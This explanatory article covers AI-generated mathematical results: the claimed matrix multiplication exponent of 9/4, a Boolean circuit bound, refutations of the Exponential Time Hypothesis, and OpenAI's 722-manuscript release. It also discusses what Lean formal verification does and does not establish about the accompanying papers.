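The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n, up to an arbitrarily small margin, that bounds the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices. The ordinary method gives 3. Splitting large matrices into blocks recursively gives about 2.81 with Strassen's scheme and about 2.79 with AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme. More elaborate methods had reached about 2.371 by 2024, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). The exponent can't be below 2 because the product has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

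OpenAI's model first lowered the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent over the complex numbers to below 2.258, and then, in a preprint of 2 October, to 9/4, or 2.25. Other researchers soon re-proved the 9/4 bound. Rafael Pass found an independent proof that constructs the method explicitly. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam proved the bound over every field, meaning any number system with division, such as the rational numbers or arithmetic modulo a prime. They also showed that this type of argument can't get below 9/4. By the end of the month, Shpilka (2026) had written up the method for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

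A different type of argument might still have done better. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that none can, so ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. Maier outlines the argument, which works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin.
2. That algorithm would make it possible to compress a certain kind of network over and over. The networks test whether all the words in a list are different, and each node looks at no more than three bits.
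3. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, which grows as a power of the length of the words.
4. Repeated compression would push a network below the minimum, so the algorithm can't exist.

The paper also gives a lower bound for each matrix size. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for n = 10,000. An earlier bound by Markus Bläser, about 2.5n², gives 250 million. Below about n = 625, Bläser's bound is stronger.

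OpenAI also proved in Lean that ω equals 9/4, which covers both October's faster method and November's lower bound. Maier describes the file that states the theorem as short and readable. In that file, a program may add, subtract and multiply, each operation counts as one unit, and the output must equal the matrix product exactly. The formal version leaves out division, which the paper allows, but this doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields because Strassen showed in 1973 that programs over such fields can do without division. The limit of n^(9/4)/2 for particular sizes is in the paper but not in the Lean proof.

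On 30 November Maier knew of no outside run of the Lean check. Five days later, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported one. The auditors rebuilt all 257,771 lines of the formal proof and ran it through two separately written checkers. Both accepted it, with no gaps and only Lean's three standard axioms. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. The second checker is a useful precaution because separately written checkers are unlikely to share the same flaw.

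### The circuit bound inside the matrix paper

Go Check Yourself credits Or Zamir and Ryan Williams with pointing out in *New Scientist* on 4 December that the theorem about lists of words also limits ordinary Boolean circuits, which consist of gates such as AND and OR. A circuit that tests whether a list contains repeats has to grow faster than the list. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind had grown only in proportion to the input, and that nobody at OpenAI had noticed the result.

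OpenAI's paper explains in prose how to turn a circuit into one of its networks, but the Lean code left this step out, and Go Check Yourself added it. A circuit with N input bits and s gates becomes a network with at most N + 3s + 2 nodes, so if the network has to be large, the circuit does too. The auditors also proved that circuits of this kind exist for every word length. Otherwise the theorem could have been trivially true, since any statement about all such circuits holds if there are none.

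This bound is another one that no experiment could detect. For a list of 2^w words with 2w bits each, it says that the circuit needs more than

(N × w^η − 3N) / 4

gates once w is large enough, where N is the total number of bits. The proof shows that some positive η works but gives no value for it. If η were 0.1, the expression would be negative until w passed 3^10, or 59,049. A list with 2^59,049 words could never exist, so the theorem may say nothing about any real list.

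### 3-SAT in less than exponential time

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", each involving three variables. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ choices for n variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that the worst-case time is exponential (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). More exactly, for some positive number δ, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest formulas.

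To refute the hypothesis, an algorithm must take fewer than 2^(δn) steps for every positive δ once n is large enough, as one that took 2^(n/log n) steps would. An algorithm that took 2^(n/1000) steps would be an enormous advance, but it wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because δ could be 1/1000 or less. Any finite set of measured running times is consistent with some very small δ, so measurements alone can't refute the hypothesis.

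OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on 26 October. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a deterministic algorithm that also counts the formula's satisfying assignments. An internal research version of Claude discovered the algorithm, and Anthropic has formalized the result in Lean. OpenAI's algorithm also counts satisfying assignments, and it handles clauses with more than three variables.

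Neither algorithm is useful in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated the input size at which OpenAI's algorithm stops being an exhaustive search, which OpenAI's paper does not give. The corresponding figure for Anthropic's algorithm comes from Voss's (2026) news report, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*.

| Algorithm | Size below which it has no advantage over exhaustive search |
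|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | 2^(10^10) variables, a number with about 3 billion digits |
| OpenAI, appendix | 2^131,071 variables and clauses, or about 10^39,456 |
| Anthropic | About 10^10,000 variables |

OpenAI's algorithm searches exhaustively on every formula that fits in a computer's memory, so each extra variable roughly doubles the worst-case time. Timing tests would therefore produce evidence for the hypothesis that the algorithm refutes.

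Szeider read the statement that Lean checked but did not assess OpenAI's proof. The statement correctly expresses the intended result, although its bound on the running time is weaker than the paper's. The weaker bound is still below exponential, so the formal theorem is enough to refute the hypothesis. The paper's exact running time depends on the written proof. Voss reported on 1 November that Impagliazzo and Paturi were reviewing OpenAI's result.

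The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mainly affects theory. Many theorems show that a problem has no fast algorithm if the hypothesis is true. Those theorems are still valid, but because the hypothesis is false, they are no longer evidence that any problem is hard. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation doesn't establish that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

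People can easily mistake an asymptotic result for a practical one. Quanta Magazine reports that over Thanksgiving weekend, rumors spread online that Anthropic could quickly factor large numbers and so break the encryption that protects the internet. The following Monday, the company instead announced an attack on an encryption method that few people use, and the attack needs a quantum computer with more qubits than there are atoms in the known universe.

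### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The 9/4 method belongs to a collection of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems.

Many of the computer science papers make asymptotic claims. The catalogue by Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, includes a method for the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The method takes on the order of 2^(0.49n) steps, while a classic method takes about 2^(0.5n). For 100 numbers, that halves the number of steps, ignoring constant factors.

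About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. For the other 400 or so, readers have only the prose, and OpenAI warned in its notes on the collection that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The day after the release, the company withdrew three of these papers, all in algebraic geometry, over a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

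Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. A proof checker is good at catching this sort of mistake. For example, it would reject a derivation of (a − b)² = a² − 2ab − b².

Errors have come to light in three of the 400 papers, less than 1%, but the true share could be higher. theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics on the social network Mastodon, quotes a reader's impression that most of the papers were hard to follow, even for experts. Errors in such papers can take a long time to find.

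A paper can come with Lean code even if Lean hasn't checked its main result. Xena, quoted by theHigherGeometer, counts 290 theorems with code and estimates that for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, and Xena suspects that the company published some of it unfinished. But a reader who sees only a "Lean" label next to a title could easily assume that the code covers the main result.

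### What a checked proof says about the paper beside it

Even when Lean has checked the right theorem, the paper's own proof may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that a second proof of a statement establishes the statement without validating the first proof. For example, a paper could give a faulty argument that the first n odd numbers add up to n², while the accompanying Lean file correctly proves the same claim by induction.

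The difference matters when other people build on the argument, because someone who reuses the faulty step elsewhere may end up with a false theorem. Two of OpenAI's withdrawn papers similarly depended on a construction that contained a mistake.

Papers and their formal proofs sometimes differ. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The analysis found differences between the Lean proof and the published argument. The matrix paper cites two companion papers for a key theorem, while the Lean proof derives what it needs without them. A mistake in a companion paper therefore couldn't undermine the formal result, but the Lean check isn't evidence that the companion papers are right.

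The formal statement may also be defective. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit of Lean benchmarks that found mistranslated problems and vacuous statements, which are true only because they apply to nothing. "Every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is vacuous in this sense. Sometimes the flaw is in the original problem. One ambiguous Erdős problem needed a second proof after mathematicians clarified its meaning.

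Claims about growth rates are easy to get subtly wrong. Someone who wanted to say that 3-SAT has a fast algorithm might write:

*For every n, there is a program that quickly solves every formula with n variables.*

This is trivially true. If no condition appears twice, there are only finitely many formulas with n variables, so a program could store every answer in a huge table and look up the right one. The intended claim is that one program quickly solves every formula, whatever n is. The two sentences use nearly the same words in a different order, and Lean would accept a valid proof of the first without any sign that it was the wrong claim.

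The usual reply is that people can audit the statements, which are far shorter than the proofs. Maier read the statement for the matrix exponent, and Szeider read the one for OpenAI's 3-SAT result. People likewise need to read only a small share of the code for the quantum algorithms that Zhang and colleagues formalized.

This is a good answer to the worry about defective statements, as long as somebody reads the statements. Xena lists tests that readers should apply to AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and says that nobody has yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's collection. Auditing the statement also doesn't check the written argument, so anyone who wants to reuse a step from that argument still has to check the step.

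### Correct but unexplained

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes about an OpenAI proof that begins where one of Yuen's own papers stopped. Yuen presumes that the proof is correct, partly because there is reportedly a Lean version, but calls the model's account of its reasoning "interesting but opaque". The account goes from a statement of the problem to a leap of intuition about which mathematical object to use, and then to some exotic calculations showing that the choice works. The site that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper gives a similar warning, labeling the text as mainly AI-generated and the level of human understanding as "some parts".

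When nobody fully understands a proof, people can overlook some of its results. The circuit bound was in OpenAI's paper from the start, but it attracted public attention only about ten days later, after outsiders had read the argument closely. Working through a proof can also reveal a method's limits. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam understood the October method well enough to prove that the same approach could never get below 9/4. This gave other researchers a reason to stop refining it, which Lean's acceptance of the method could not have done.

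According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release called it "the beginning, not the completion". The commenters theHigherGeometer quotes similarly predict that people will eventually read the proofs, fix them where necessary and write enlightening versions, but that this will take time. When an AI system solved an Erdős problem earlier in the year, Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, described the result as correct but said it challenged how mathematicians check proofs, credit ideas and keep research open to everyone.

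Language models may be able to do some of the explaining. One reader of the October papers asked Claude for a clearer version of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and got one. But Lean checks only formal proofs, so a rewritten explanation can contain a plausible mistake even when the theorem is true, and a person has to read it to check for one.
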